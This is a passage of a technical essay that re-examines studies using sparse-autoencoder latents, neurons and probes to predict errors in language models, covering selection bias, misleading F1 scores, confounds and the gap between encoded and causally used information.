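Tahimic and Cheng (2025) report the t-statistics of their top latents, test those latents on other problems, and give enough figures to check most of their conclusions. They had Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, write one program for each of about 1,000 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, and it solved 29.9% of them. They used half of the problems to select latents, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the remaining 40% for evaluation.

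Tahimic and Cheng adapted their method from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which used the same split to find a latent that predicts wrong answers about films, cities and songs. Ferrando and colleagues scored each latent by its lowest t across the different kinds of entity, so a latent that worked only for films could not rank first. Tahimic and Cheng instead ranked latents on all problems together and took the one with the largest t in each direction. The top latent for correct code was in layer 16, with a t of 5.086, and the top latent for incorrect code was in layer 19, with a t of 5.680.

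### About 426,000 candidates

The latents come from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of sparse autoencoders. Two sizes cover all 26 layers of this model, with 16,384 and 65,536 latents per layer. Tahimic and Cheng describe an eightfold expansion of the model's 2,304 dimensions, which points to the smaller size. The five latents they identify by number are also all numbered below 16,384, which would happen only about once in a thousand times if the numbers were spread evenly up to 65,536. The search therefore started with 26 × 16,384 = 425,984 latents.

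Before ranking the latents, Tahimic and Cheng removed those that fire on more than 2% of tokens in a sample of general text. This can't have shortened the list much. If 100 latents per layer fire on an average token, at most 100/0.02 = 5,000 latents per layer can fire on more than 2% of tokens, which leaves at least 296,000 candidates across all layers. The filter probably removed far fewer than 5,000 per layer. In the autoencoders that *Jumping Ahead* (2024) examined, fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens.

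The table shows what the search would find if no latent were related to correctness, assuming independent, normally distributed t-statistics. The last row is for the larger autoencoders.

| Candidates | Average largest t | 95th percentile | Chance of 5.086 or more | Chance of 5.680 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 1.8% | 0.07% |
| 296,000 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| 425,984 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 7.5% | 0.3% |
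| 1,703,936 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 27% | 1.1% |

With 425,984 candidates, the score for correct code is unremarkable, but the score for incorrect code would rarely occur by chance. The heavier tails of the t-distribution raise the two probabilities to about 14% and 0.7%, respectively, but the conclusion is the same.

The assumptions behind the table could be wrong in either direction. Many latents probably never fire at the last token, because every prompt ends with the same line, "# Solution:". Neighbouring layers also carry similar information. If these two factors reduced the search to 100,000 effective candidates, 5.086 would be significant too.

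On the other hand, latents that fire rarely can reach a large t by chance more often than the normal distribution predicts. Suppose a latent fires with equal strength on 30 problems in the selection half, and the model fails all 30. Welch's t is then about 5.7. Because the model fails 70% of all problems, this happens by chance about once in 65,000 times, whereas under the normal distribution the probability would be less than one in 100 million. With 5,000 such latents, the search would produce a t of this size in about 7% of datasets. Repeating the search with shuffled labels would have accounted for both effects.

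### Averages over non-zero activations

The paper's formula for t also uses the wrong sample size. It computes the means and standard deviations from non-zero activations only, but divides by the total number of programs, including those on which the latent is zero. If a latent fires on a share f of the programs in both groups, the standard error is too small and t is too large by a factor of 1/√f, which is about 4.5 for a latent that fires on 5% of programs. Among just 100 unrelated latents of this kind, the largest t would average about 11.

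A search over hundreds of thousands of latents must have included many that fire this rarely, so a maximum of only 5.680 is hard to reconcile with the formula. Tahimic and Cheng may have excluded rare latents, or computed an ordinary t and described it incorrectly. Ferrando and colleagues' formula has no restriction to non-zero values.

The two winning latents fire often enough that the problem has little effect on their own scores. The percentages in the paper match an evaluation set of 388 problems, of which the model solved 116 and failed 272. The latent for incorrect code flags 381 of the 388. If a flag means that the activation is above a positive threshold, this latent fires on at least 98% of problems, and its t is at most about 1% too large. The latent for correct code flags 265 problems, or 68%. In the worst case, its t would fall from 5.086 to about 4.4.

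### The effect on held-out problems

Both latents have an AUROC of about 0.6 on the evaluation problems. With 116 solved and 272 failed problems, the AUROC of an unrelated latent has a standard deviation of 0.032, so 0.6 is about three standard deviations above chance (p ≈ 0.002). This is better evidence than the t-statistics from the selection half because it involves only two tests. It suggests that even the latent with the unremarkable score of 5.086 is related to correctness.

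Tahimic and Cheng also used only the selection half to choose the layer, searching all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues measured how much this can change accuracy in a related task, picking the one correct program out of four. On one benchmark, accuracy was 56.7% when they chose the layer on validation data, and would have been 61.6% if they had chosen it on the test data.

To compare the effect sizes, the t of 5.680 has to be converted to d. The selection half contains roughly 146 solved and 341 failed problems, which gives

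$$d \approx 5.680\sqrt{\frac{1}{146}+\frac{1}{341}} \approx 0.56$$

The bell-curve formula converts this to an AUROC of 0.65. The reported AUROC of 0.6 corresponds to a d of 0.36, about a third smaller. The winner's curse would produce this kind of drop.

This comparison is approximate because it assumes that activations are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, and because the paper rounds the AUROC to one decimal place. Sampling error matters even more. An AUROC of 0.6 on 388 problems has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.66, which corresponds to a d between roughly 0.13 and 0.6, a range that includes the original 0.56.

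### F1 against a constant answer

The study's main claim is that the model has a reliable signal for incorrect code but no comparable signal for correct code. Tahimic and Cheng base this on F1, which is 0.821 for the incorrect-code latent and 0.504 for the correct-code latent. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that belong to the class, with recall, the share of the class that gets flagged. In terms of true positives, false positives and false negatives, it is

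$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Flagging every program gives an F1 of 2b/(1 + b), where b is the share of programs that belong to the class, because the true positives are b, the false positives are 1 − b, and there are no false negatives. The model fails 70.1% of the problems, so always answering "incorrect" has an F1 of 1.402/1.701 = 0.824, slightly higher than the latent's.

| Latent and model | Share of programs in the class | F1 of the constant answer | F1 of the latent |
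|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect code, base model | 70.1% | 0.824 | 0.821 |
| Correct code, base model | 29.9% | 0.460 | 0.504 |
| Incorrect code, instruction-tuned model | 61.6% | 0.762 | 0.772 |

The latent scores so close to the constant answer because it flags almost every program, 381 of the 388. Of those 381 programs, 268 fail. Of the seven it does not flag, four also fail.

Choosing a threshold to maximise F1 leads to this behaviour. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that when a score is uninformative, flagging everything maximises F1. They also showed that if a classifier outputs accurate probabilities, the best threshold is half the highest F1 it can reach. For an F1 of 0.82, that means flagging every program with a failure probability above 41%. When 70% of programs fail and the signal is weak, nearly all programs exceed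 that threshold.

The difference between 0.821 and 0.504 therefore comes mostly from the model failing more often than it succeeds. The two latents have similar AUROCs, and at the thresholds used in the paper, the correct-code latent is actually the more informative one:

| | Flags among 116 solved problems | Flags among 272 failed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect-code latent | 113 (97%) | 268 (99%) |
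| Correct-code latent | 96 (83%) | 169 (62%) |

The gap in the second row has a p-value of about 0.00006. A developer looking for errors would do better to review the 123 programs that the correct-code latent does not flag. Of these, 103 (84%) fail, compared with 70% of the programs that the incorrect-code latent flags.

Base rates can also explain the study's results on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1.4, the F1 for incorrect code increased from 0.821 to 0.986, and Tahimic and Cheng concluded that error detection stayed intact or improved. But always answering "incorrect" would also score 0.986 if the model failed about 97% of the problems, and a small model makes many more mistakes at high temperature. F1 alone can't show whether the latent became better at distinguishing incorrect code from correct code.

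In the instruction-tuned model, the same latent has an F1 of 0.772, which is 0.010 higher than the F1 from giving the same answer every time. This is weak support for the claim that error detection carries over from the base model.

### What the interventions changed

For steering, Tahimic and Cheng selected two other latents by comparing how often each latent fired on correct and incorrect programs. The largest differences were 22.1 percentage points for correct code and 20.1 for incorrect code. If a latent fires on half of the problems, chance alone gives this difference a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so 22.1 points is 4.5 standard deviations. A search through tens of thousands of such latents could produce a difference that large by chance. If the latent fires on only a fifth of the problems, 22.1 points is 5.6 standard deviations, which would be much harder to attribute to chance.

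Adding the correct-code direction to the model's activations fixed 11 of the 272 failed programs and broke 17 of the 116 correct ones, so steering on every problem would lower the number solved from 116 to 110. The paper reports both rates and advises against constant steering. It gives p < 0.001 for the corrections, but one of its two comparisons is with the unsteered model. That model's rate of change is zero by definition, so a single corrected program would be enough to reject that baseline. The comparison with a control latent is more useful.

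The control is most informative in the experiment where Tahimic and Cheng altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write a given direction into its activation vectors. Removing the correct-code direction broke 97 of the 116 correct programs. Removing the control direction broke 22, so the procedure can do some damage by itself, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Without the correct-code direction, the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all. It clearly relies on this direction to produce code, but this doesn't show that the direction distinguishes correct code from incorrect code.

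Tahimic and Cheng used one latent from layer 1 as the control for latents in layers 16 and 25. They chose it because it does not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, but a latent that never fires on these prompts would also meet that condition. A stronger control would have used more latents. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, steered with ten random latents from the same layer as the latent they were testing and reported the spread of the results.

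The paper reports that the incorrect-code direction failed. Removing it fixed 6 failed programs, while removing the control fixed 15. Adding it at a strength of 287, about ten times the strength used for correct code, made the model repeat the character "8".

### Which conclusions survive

The study's evidence supports a modest version of its claim about prediction. Before Gemma 2 2B writes a program, single latents weakly predict whether the program will be correct, even on problems that were not used to select those latents. The evidence does not support the claims that the model reliably detects errors or that it represents incorrect code better than correct code.

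The proposal to steer only when the incorrect-code latent predicts an error also fails at the reported threshold, because the latent flags 113 of the 116 programs that are already correct and would still trigger steering on them. Steering only on the 123 problems that the correct-code latent does not flag would be more sensible. If steering worked at the same rates there, it would fix about four programs and break about three.

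Tahimic and Cheng also advise developers to give models test cases rather than longer problem descriptions. They found that steering towards correct code raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points, while steering towards incorrect code lowered it by 12.7. But the second figure comes from the intervention that made the model repeat "8", and neither figure measures how well the model does with different prompts. An experiment that varied the number of test cases and the length of the description would test the advice directly.

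Even the weak predictive signal may not carry over to other programming tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted directions on an extended version of MBPP and used them to choose among four programs for each problem in BigCodeBench, a benchmark with more complex tasks. They chose the correct program 35.2% of the time, compared with 56.7% when they used directions fitted on BigCodeBench itself and 25% for guessing. They used other models and evaluated finished programs, so the result may not apply to latents measured before the model writes its first line of code.

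## What a dimension that passes the tests shows

Suppose the researcher has avoided both errors, and one of the 4,096 dimensions passes the corrected threshold and has a d of 0.5 on new outputs, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64. Correct and incorrect outputs then differ on this dimension, and an error detector could use it. However small its p-value, a t-test alone does not show that the model stores correctness in the dimension, that the dimension represents correctness rather than something that tends to accompany it, or that it influences whether the model answers correctly, though researchers often make these claims.

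### The dimensions depend on the choice of axes

An activation vector is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and its dimensions are the coordinates of that point. Rotating the axes changes every coordinate but leaves all distances and angles the same. If R is the rotation matrix, the vector h becomes Rh. A probe with weights w computes the score wᵀh, and after the rotation the weights Rw give the same score:

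$$(Rw)^\top (Rh) = w^\top R^\top R\,h = w^\top h$$

Every linear probe on the original vectors therefore has an exact counterpart on the rotated ones. The effect sizes of single dimensions can change completely. Suppose the dimensions are uncorrelated within each group and all have a standard deviation of 1. The best possible direction then has an effect size D with

$$D^2 = d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_{4096}^2$$

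because D is the distance between the two group averages. If D is 1.5, one choice of axes puts the whole difference into a single dimension with d = 1.5. Another spreads it evenly, so that each dimension has a d of 1.5/64 = 0.02, far too small to detect with 100 outputs per group. A probe could read exactly the same information in both cases.

In a language model, the layers read and write activation vectors through weight matrices. Rotating all the vectors and adjusting the matrices to compensate would leave the model's outputs unchanged, so the architecture gives the individual dimensions no special role. Training may still treat some dimensions differently from others, so those of a real model are probably not an entirely random choice of axes.

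Neurons are more plausible natural units than embedding dimensions. Inside a feed-forward block, the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the block computes. But even a neuron that responds to only one concept may not hold all the information about something as broad as correctness. Hundreds of such neurons could each be slightly more active on wrong answers.

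### Many large differences, none of them decisive

Two groups can differ greatly in many dimensions without any one dimension being decisive. For example, *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues, 2026) compared cultivated with uncultivated land in Maine using Google's AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite data for each ten-metre square of land in a vector of 64 dimensions. In 31 of these dimensions, d was at least 0.8 in absolute value, and the largest was near 2.0.

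Even at a d of 2.0, the two classes overlap a lot. If both follow bell curves with equal spread, a cutoff halfway between their averages classifies about 84% of pixels correctly at d = 2.0 and only 66% at d = 0.8. A linear classifier that used all 64 dimensions reached 92.4% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. A simpler rule, which assigns each pixel to the class whose average vector is closer in angle, was right 90.2% of the time. Since that rule depends only on angles, rotating the axes would change the effect sizes of all 64 dimensions without changing the rule's accuracy.

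The absolute d averaged 0.80. If the dimensions were uncorrelated within each class, the formula above would give a combined d of at least 6.4, enough to classify more than 99.9% of pixels correctly. The real accuracy is much lower, so the dimensions must share much of their noise. Even weak correlations can greatly reduce the combined d. If all 4,096 dimensions in the running example had a d of 0.30 and every pair had a correlation of 0.04, their average would have a d of about 1.5, compared with 19 if they were uncorrelated.

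Whether a few dimensions are enough depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. Mughees and colleagues cite earlier work in which eight AlphaEarth dimensions reached 98% of the accuracy achieved with all of them for cropland. But they argue that no dimension can be dropped without losing accuracy, because removing the three least useful ones lowered the accuracy of both classifiers they tried. The losses were 0.07 and 0.15 percentage points, or 21 and 45 of 30,000 test pixels, so they may be due to chance.

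Vankadaru and colleagues found a similar redundancy in four language models with seven or eight billion parameters, three of them specialised in medicine. They collected about 21,000 answers to medical questions from each model and trained probes to detect the wrong ones. Probes trained on random sets of 500 neurons from the best layer had AUROCs between 0.763 and 0.859, almost the same as the best probes. They did better than probes trained on the whole layer, probably because a probe with more than 10,000 weights overfits. Picking the neurons with the highest individual AUROCs helped only in sets smaller than about 50. On average, the top 50 neurons at one token position shared at most about three with the top 50 at another.

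These results are evidence against the existence of a small set of special neurons. But the probes were probably detecting, in part, which set of questions an answer belonged to.

### Topic, difficulty and familiarity

The medical study pools four sets of questions with very different error rates. BioMistral, for example, answered 61% of the questions in one set of medical entrance-exam questions incorrectly, but only 4.5% of those in a set generated automatically from research abstracts. A predictor that knows nothing about an answer except which set the question came from can therefore rank answers quite well. Its AUROC follows from the published counts:

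| Model | Best probe, all questions | Knowing only the question set | Probe within the largest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.72 | 0.661 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.796 | 0.77 | 0.582 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.767 | 0.76 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.863 | 0.67 | 0.785 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the probe does barely better than knowing the question set alone, and within the largest set it is not far above chance. Llama's probe, however, detects much more than the question set. The confound also weakens the finding about random neurons, because almost any few hundred neurons would reveal whether a question describes a patient or a research abstract. Randomly chosen neurons could therefore score well even if the information about errors were concentrated in a few neurons.

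None of the corrections in the earlier sections removes a confound, because the difference between the groups is real. Suppose half of the 200 problems in the running example concern text processing and half concern geometry, and the model solves 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second. A dimension that depends only on the topic, and whose average is one standard deviation higher for text processing than for geometry, will average 0.6 standard deviations higher on correct outputs than on incorrect ones, which gives a d of 0.56. New data would confirm this value, and more data would make the p-value smaller. Within each topic, however, correct and incorrect outputs do not differ on this dimension. The researcher can detect the confound by comparing correct and incorrect outputs separately for each topic, or by shuffling labels only within topics in the permutation test.

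Prompt length and difficulty can create the same problem, though difficulty is harder to measure independently of whether the model succeeds. Comparing a correct and an incorrect output for the same prompt holds both constant. This works only if the researcher reads the vectors after the model has begun its answer, because the two outputs have the same vector at the last token of the prompt.

Researchers can easily mistake familiarity for correctness, because models make fewer mistakes about things that appeared often in their training data. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, using 12,293 factual prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might answer "Chicago" because it has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago. The same link would give a correct answer if the prompt asked where Obama had studied.

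To find errors of this kind, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the name in the prompt and measured how much its predictions changed. They counted an error as based on a learned association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 such errors and 7,381 others. Detectors separated the other errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but the association-based errors with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, and much less whether the answer is true.

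A test on all errors together would have hidden this. The AUROC for a mixed group is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by size. Since 84% of the errors were the easily detected kind, the overall AUROC would be between 0.80 and 0.89.

The study's result follows partly from how the researchers sorted the errors. They used the model's internal reliance on the name, so errors in the first category had to resemble correct answers in at least that respect. Other evidence doesn't depend on the attention measurement in the same way. The model was right 5% of the time about the people and places with the fewest Wikipedia page views, compared with 52% for those with the most. When the researchers trained the model to decline questions it would get wrong and answer the rest, it learned to decline 82% of the questions that led to easily detected errors, but only 33% of those that led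 to errors based on associations.

Another way to look for confounds is to measure how much activation vectors add to information available without them. Li and colleagues, in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, found small gains when they did this, as described earlier, and one of their tasks shows why. It asked models to recall codes from a cybersecurity catalogue, and an answer was wrong if the code didn't exist. For Qwen2.5 7B, using the activation vectors alone gave an AUROC of 0.944. Using the text of the code alone gave 0.983, which left almost no room for improvement. This result is weak evidence about tasks where the wording of an answer reveals less about whether it is correct.

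On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 usually explained its choice. Adding activation vectors to a simpler predictor that used only the text of the chosen option raised the AUROC by 0.060, but the gain fell to 0.039 when the simpler predictor also used the explanation. A researcher who compares a dimension with prompt length alone will therefore probably overestimate how much new information the dimension carries.

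### Comparing the result with a randomised network

A researcher can test, without measuring each confound, whether an untrained network would give the same result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which used an untrained BERT to produce a map of chance correlations, formalizes this test. The researcher repeats the full analysis on copies of the network with new random weights. The p-value for a result such as a probe's accuracy is then calculated as in the permutation test, with the random copies in place of the shuffles. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

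Shuffling the labels shows what the search would find if the vectors were unrelated to the labels. The random-network test instead keeps the real texts and labels. The network's vectors still depend on the words, so a probe can pick up differences in vocabulary between the groups.

The paper reports three such comparisons. In the first, probes at every layer of a trained BERT predicted sentiment from 1,000 reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. In the second, the probes predicted parts of speech, and only those at the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain this information, because it is largely available from the words themselves.

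The third comparison keeps more of the trained network. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia 160M, a small language model. The random copies had new weights in their layers but kept the trained word vectors, which alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained network's final layers scored far outside the range of the random copies, so the layers had learned something about geography beyond what the word vectors contained. Replacing all the weights would not have separated the layers' contribution from that of the word vectors.

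In the running example, the researcher would run the 200 texts through random copies of the model and keep the labels from the trained one. A dimension in a random copy is unrelated to the dimension with the same number in the trained model, so the fair comparison is between the largest effect size in the trained model and the largest in each copy. If the copies produce equally large effects, the words of the texts are enough to explain the difference. If the trained model produces a larger one, it has learned something relevant, but that could still be familiarity.

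### Encoded and used information

A dimension can carry information about correctness without affecting the model's answer, just as a thermometer carries information about the weather without affecting it. Researchers had already distinguished information that a model encodes from information that it uses. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) applied this distinction to single dimensions, which they call "neurons", in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They studied grammatical properties such as number and tense in a multilingual version of BERT, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

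Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 dimensions in three ways. Two rankings came from probes, and the third used the plain difference between the group averages. A ranking that was good for prediction was not necessarily good for changing the model. The plain difference did not excel when probes predicted the property from the top dimensions. But when they altered the top dimensions, the top dimensions by plain difference were more often ones the model used than those from the other two rankings. Part of this advantage may come from scale, since a raw difference favours dimensions with large values, and altering those moves the vector further.

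Guo and colleagues prove that tests on activations and outputs alone generally cannot determine the effect of an intervention. Let F(h) be the log-probability of some answer as a function of the activations h. If a researcher adds a small change Δ to h, the effect is approximately Δᵀ∇F(h), where the gradient ∇F contains the slope of F along each axis. The researcher knows F only at the activations that real prompts produced. Now take one of these, h₀, and any vector ζ at right angles to all the differences between observed activations, and define

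$$F_\zeta(h) = F(h) + \zeta^\top (h - h_0)$$

The two functions agree on every observed prompt, so every t-test, AUROC and probe gives identical results for both. But the effect of the change Δ differs between them by Δᵀζ, which can be any number unless Δ is a weighted sum of the observed differences. In the running example, 200 outputs give at most 199 independent differences in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a change to a single dimension will almost never be such a sum.

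For example, two dimensions can always have the same value even though the model's answer depends only on the second. Any test ranks them equally, but changing the first does not change the answer.

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient, which supplies the missing information. Guo and colleagues compared gradients with probes in four models, using latents instead of dimensions. The gradient's typical slope was only 3% to 5% of the probe's. They then set single latents to zero and checked whether the log-probability of the answer rose or fell. Among the latents with any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%.

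The probe scored below the 50% expected from guessing, mainly because of how the researchers counted misses. The probe read only the last token, and many latents fire only on earlier ones. For those latents it predicted no change, which counted as a miss. In three of the four models, about a third of the latents had a noticeable effect according to the gradient but almost none according to the probe. The fourth model had few such cases, but its results cover only 23 latents. The experiment is strong evidence that gradients predict the effects of small interventions well, but weaker evidence that probes mispredict the direction when they read the right tokens.

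The difference also matters for choosing which latents to change. In 28 combinations of model and task, the latent with the largest gradient effect also had the largest real effect 16 times. The latent ranked most useful for prediction had the largest real effect three times, and the latent ranked highest by the probe's weights did once. In a separate test, the researchers zeroed sets of up to ten latents on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by rank tests or correlations for every model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the difference in group averages in most cases but not all, which fits Antverg and Belinkov's result for that ranking. But gradients describe only small changes. When the researchers steered with five times a latent's highest observed activation, the effect predicted from the gradient was usually off by more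 than half.

### H-Neurons and a re-examination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a predictive and a causal claim about a very small set of neurons. They asked six models each trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For every neuron, they measured the length of its contribution to the layer's output on the answer tokens, divided by the length of the whole output. They then trained a probe with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons (H for hallucination). They make up less than 0.1% of all neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, there are about 35 of them among 348,160 neurons.

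Probes on these neurons were right about 70% to 84% of new trivia answers, half of which were wrong, compared with 56% to 68% for probes on the same number of random neurons. They also did better than probes on random neurons on web and biomedical questions in all six models. This is good evidence that the selection found useful predictors. But the questions a model always gets right are probably also about more familiar subjects than the ones it always gets wrong, so the neurons may partly reflect how familiar the subject is.

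For the causal test, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and carry out harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general and that inventing an answer is one form of it.

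They chose the strength of the penalty partly by how well a model still answered trivia questions with the selected neurons switched off. This favours sets of neurons whose removal does little damage to trivia answers, but not sets with any particular effect on compliance. In that respect the evidence is stronger than the suppression results of *Truth Neurons*, where the researchers adjusted thresholds until accuracy fell. However, an effect on compliance doesn't show that the neurons affect factual errors.

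In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The selected neurons still predicted hallucinations. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe with only nine neurons had an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia, one with eight had 0.97 on biomedical questions, and one with four had 0.63 on web questions. The researchers conclude that their detection gaps on trivia and biomedical questions exceed the original ones, but the figures aren't comparable because theirs are AUROCs minus 0.5, while the original gaps are differences in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons.

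The selected neurons were partly interchangeable. Of the 22 selected in Gemma 3 4B, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had not selected. When several inputs carry nearly the same information, the kind of penalty the probe uses tends to keep one and drop the others, and which one it keeps can depend on small changes in the data. On resampled trivia data, two selections of ten neurons would typically share about six. A different penalty, which spreads weight among similar neurons, ranked at most a quarter of the H-Neurons near the top.

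The choice of neurons is not arbitrary, though, because the trivia and biomedical selections shared four, and two random selections of this size from 348,160 neurons would almost never share any. No neuron appeared in all three selections, yet the probe trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.72 on web questions and 0.87 on biomedical ones. Cavus and colleagues reasonably interpret the H-Neurons as representatives of a larger group of neurons that together carry the signal.

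Their causal results are weaker than they suggest:

| Model and questions | Accuracy, unchanged | H-Neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

The researchers report significant effects beyond those of random neurons, but their tests compare the model with H-Neurons switched off to the unchanged model. On trivia, the gap between H-Neurons and random neurons is one percentage point, or five of the 500 questions. On biomedical questions, switching off random neurons changed accuracy twice as much as switching off H-Neurons did, and in the opposite direction.

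Accuracy also fell when the H-Neurons were off, though it should have risen if they only caused errors. The original theory could explain this, because a less compliant model might refuse more questions, and the scoring counted refusals as wrong. Counting refusals separately could test this explanation.

The medical study compared targeted changes with random ones more directly. Vankadaru and colleagues steered the neurons with the largest contributions, steered along two directions that separated correct from wrong answers, and tested the effects on held-out questions. Steering the selected neurons changed the models' outputs by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 0.0096. Targeted steering had no significant advantage in any of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and stronger steering didn't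 make correct answers more likely.

Several of these comparisons had little chance of finding an effect because fewer than 50 of the held-out answers were wrong. The researchers also steered mainly at the layer where detection was best, which may not be the layer where a change has the most influence. They conclude that errors can be read from the neurons but not controlled through them, at least with these methods. For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the confound is a simpler explanation. If the selected neurons mostly track which set a question came from, we would not expect steering them to correct the answer.
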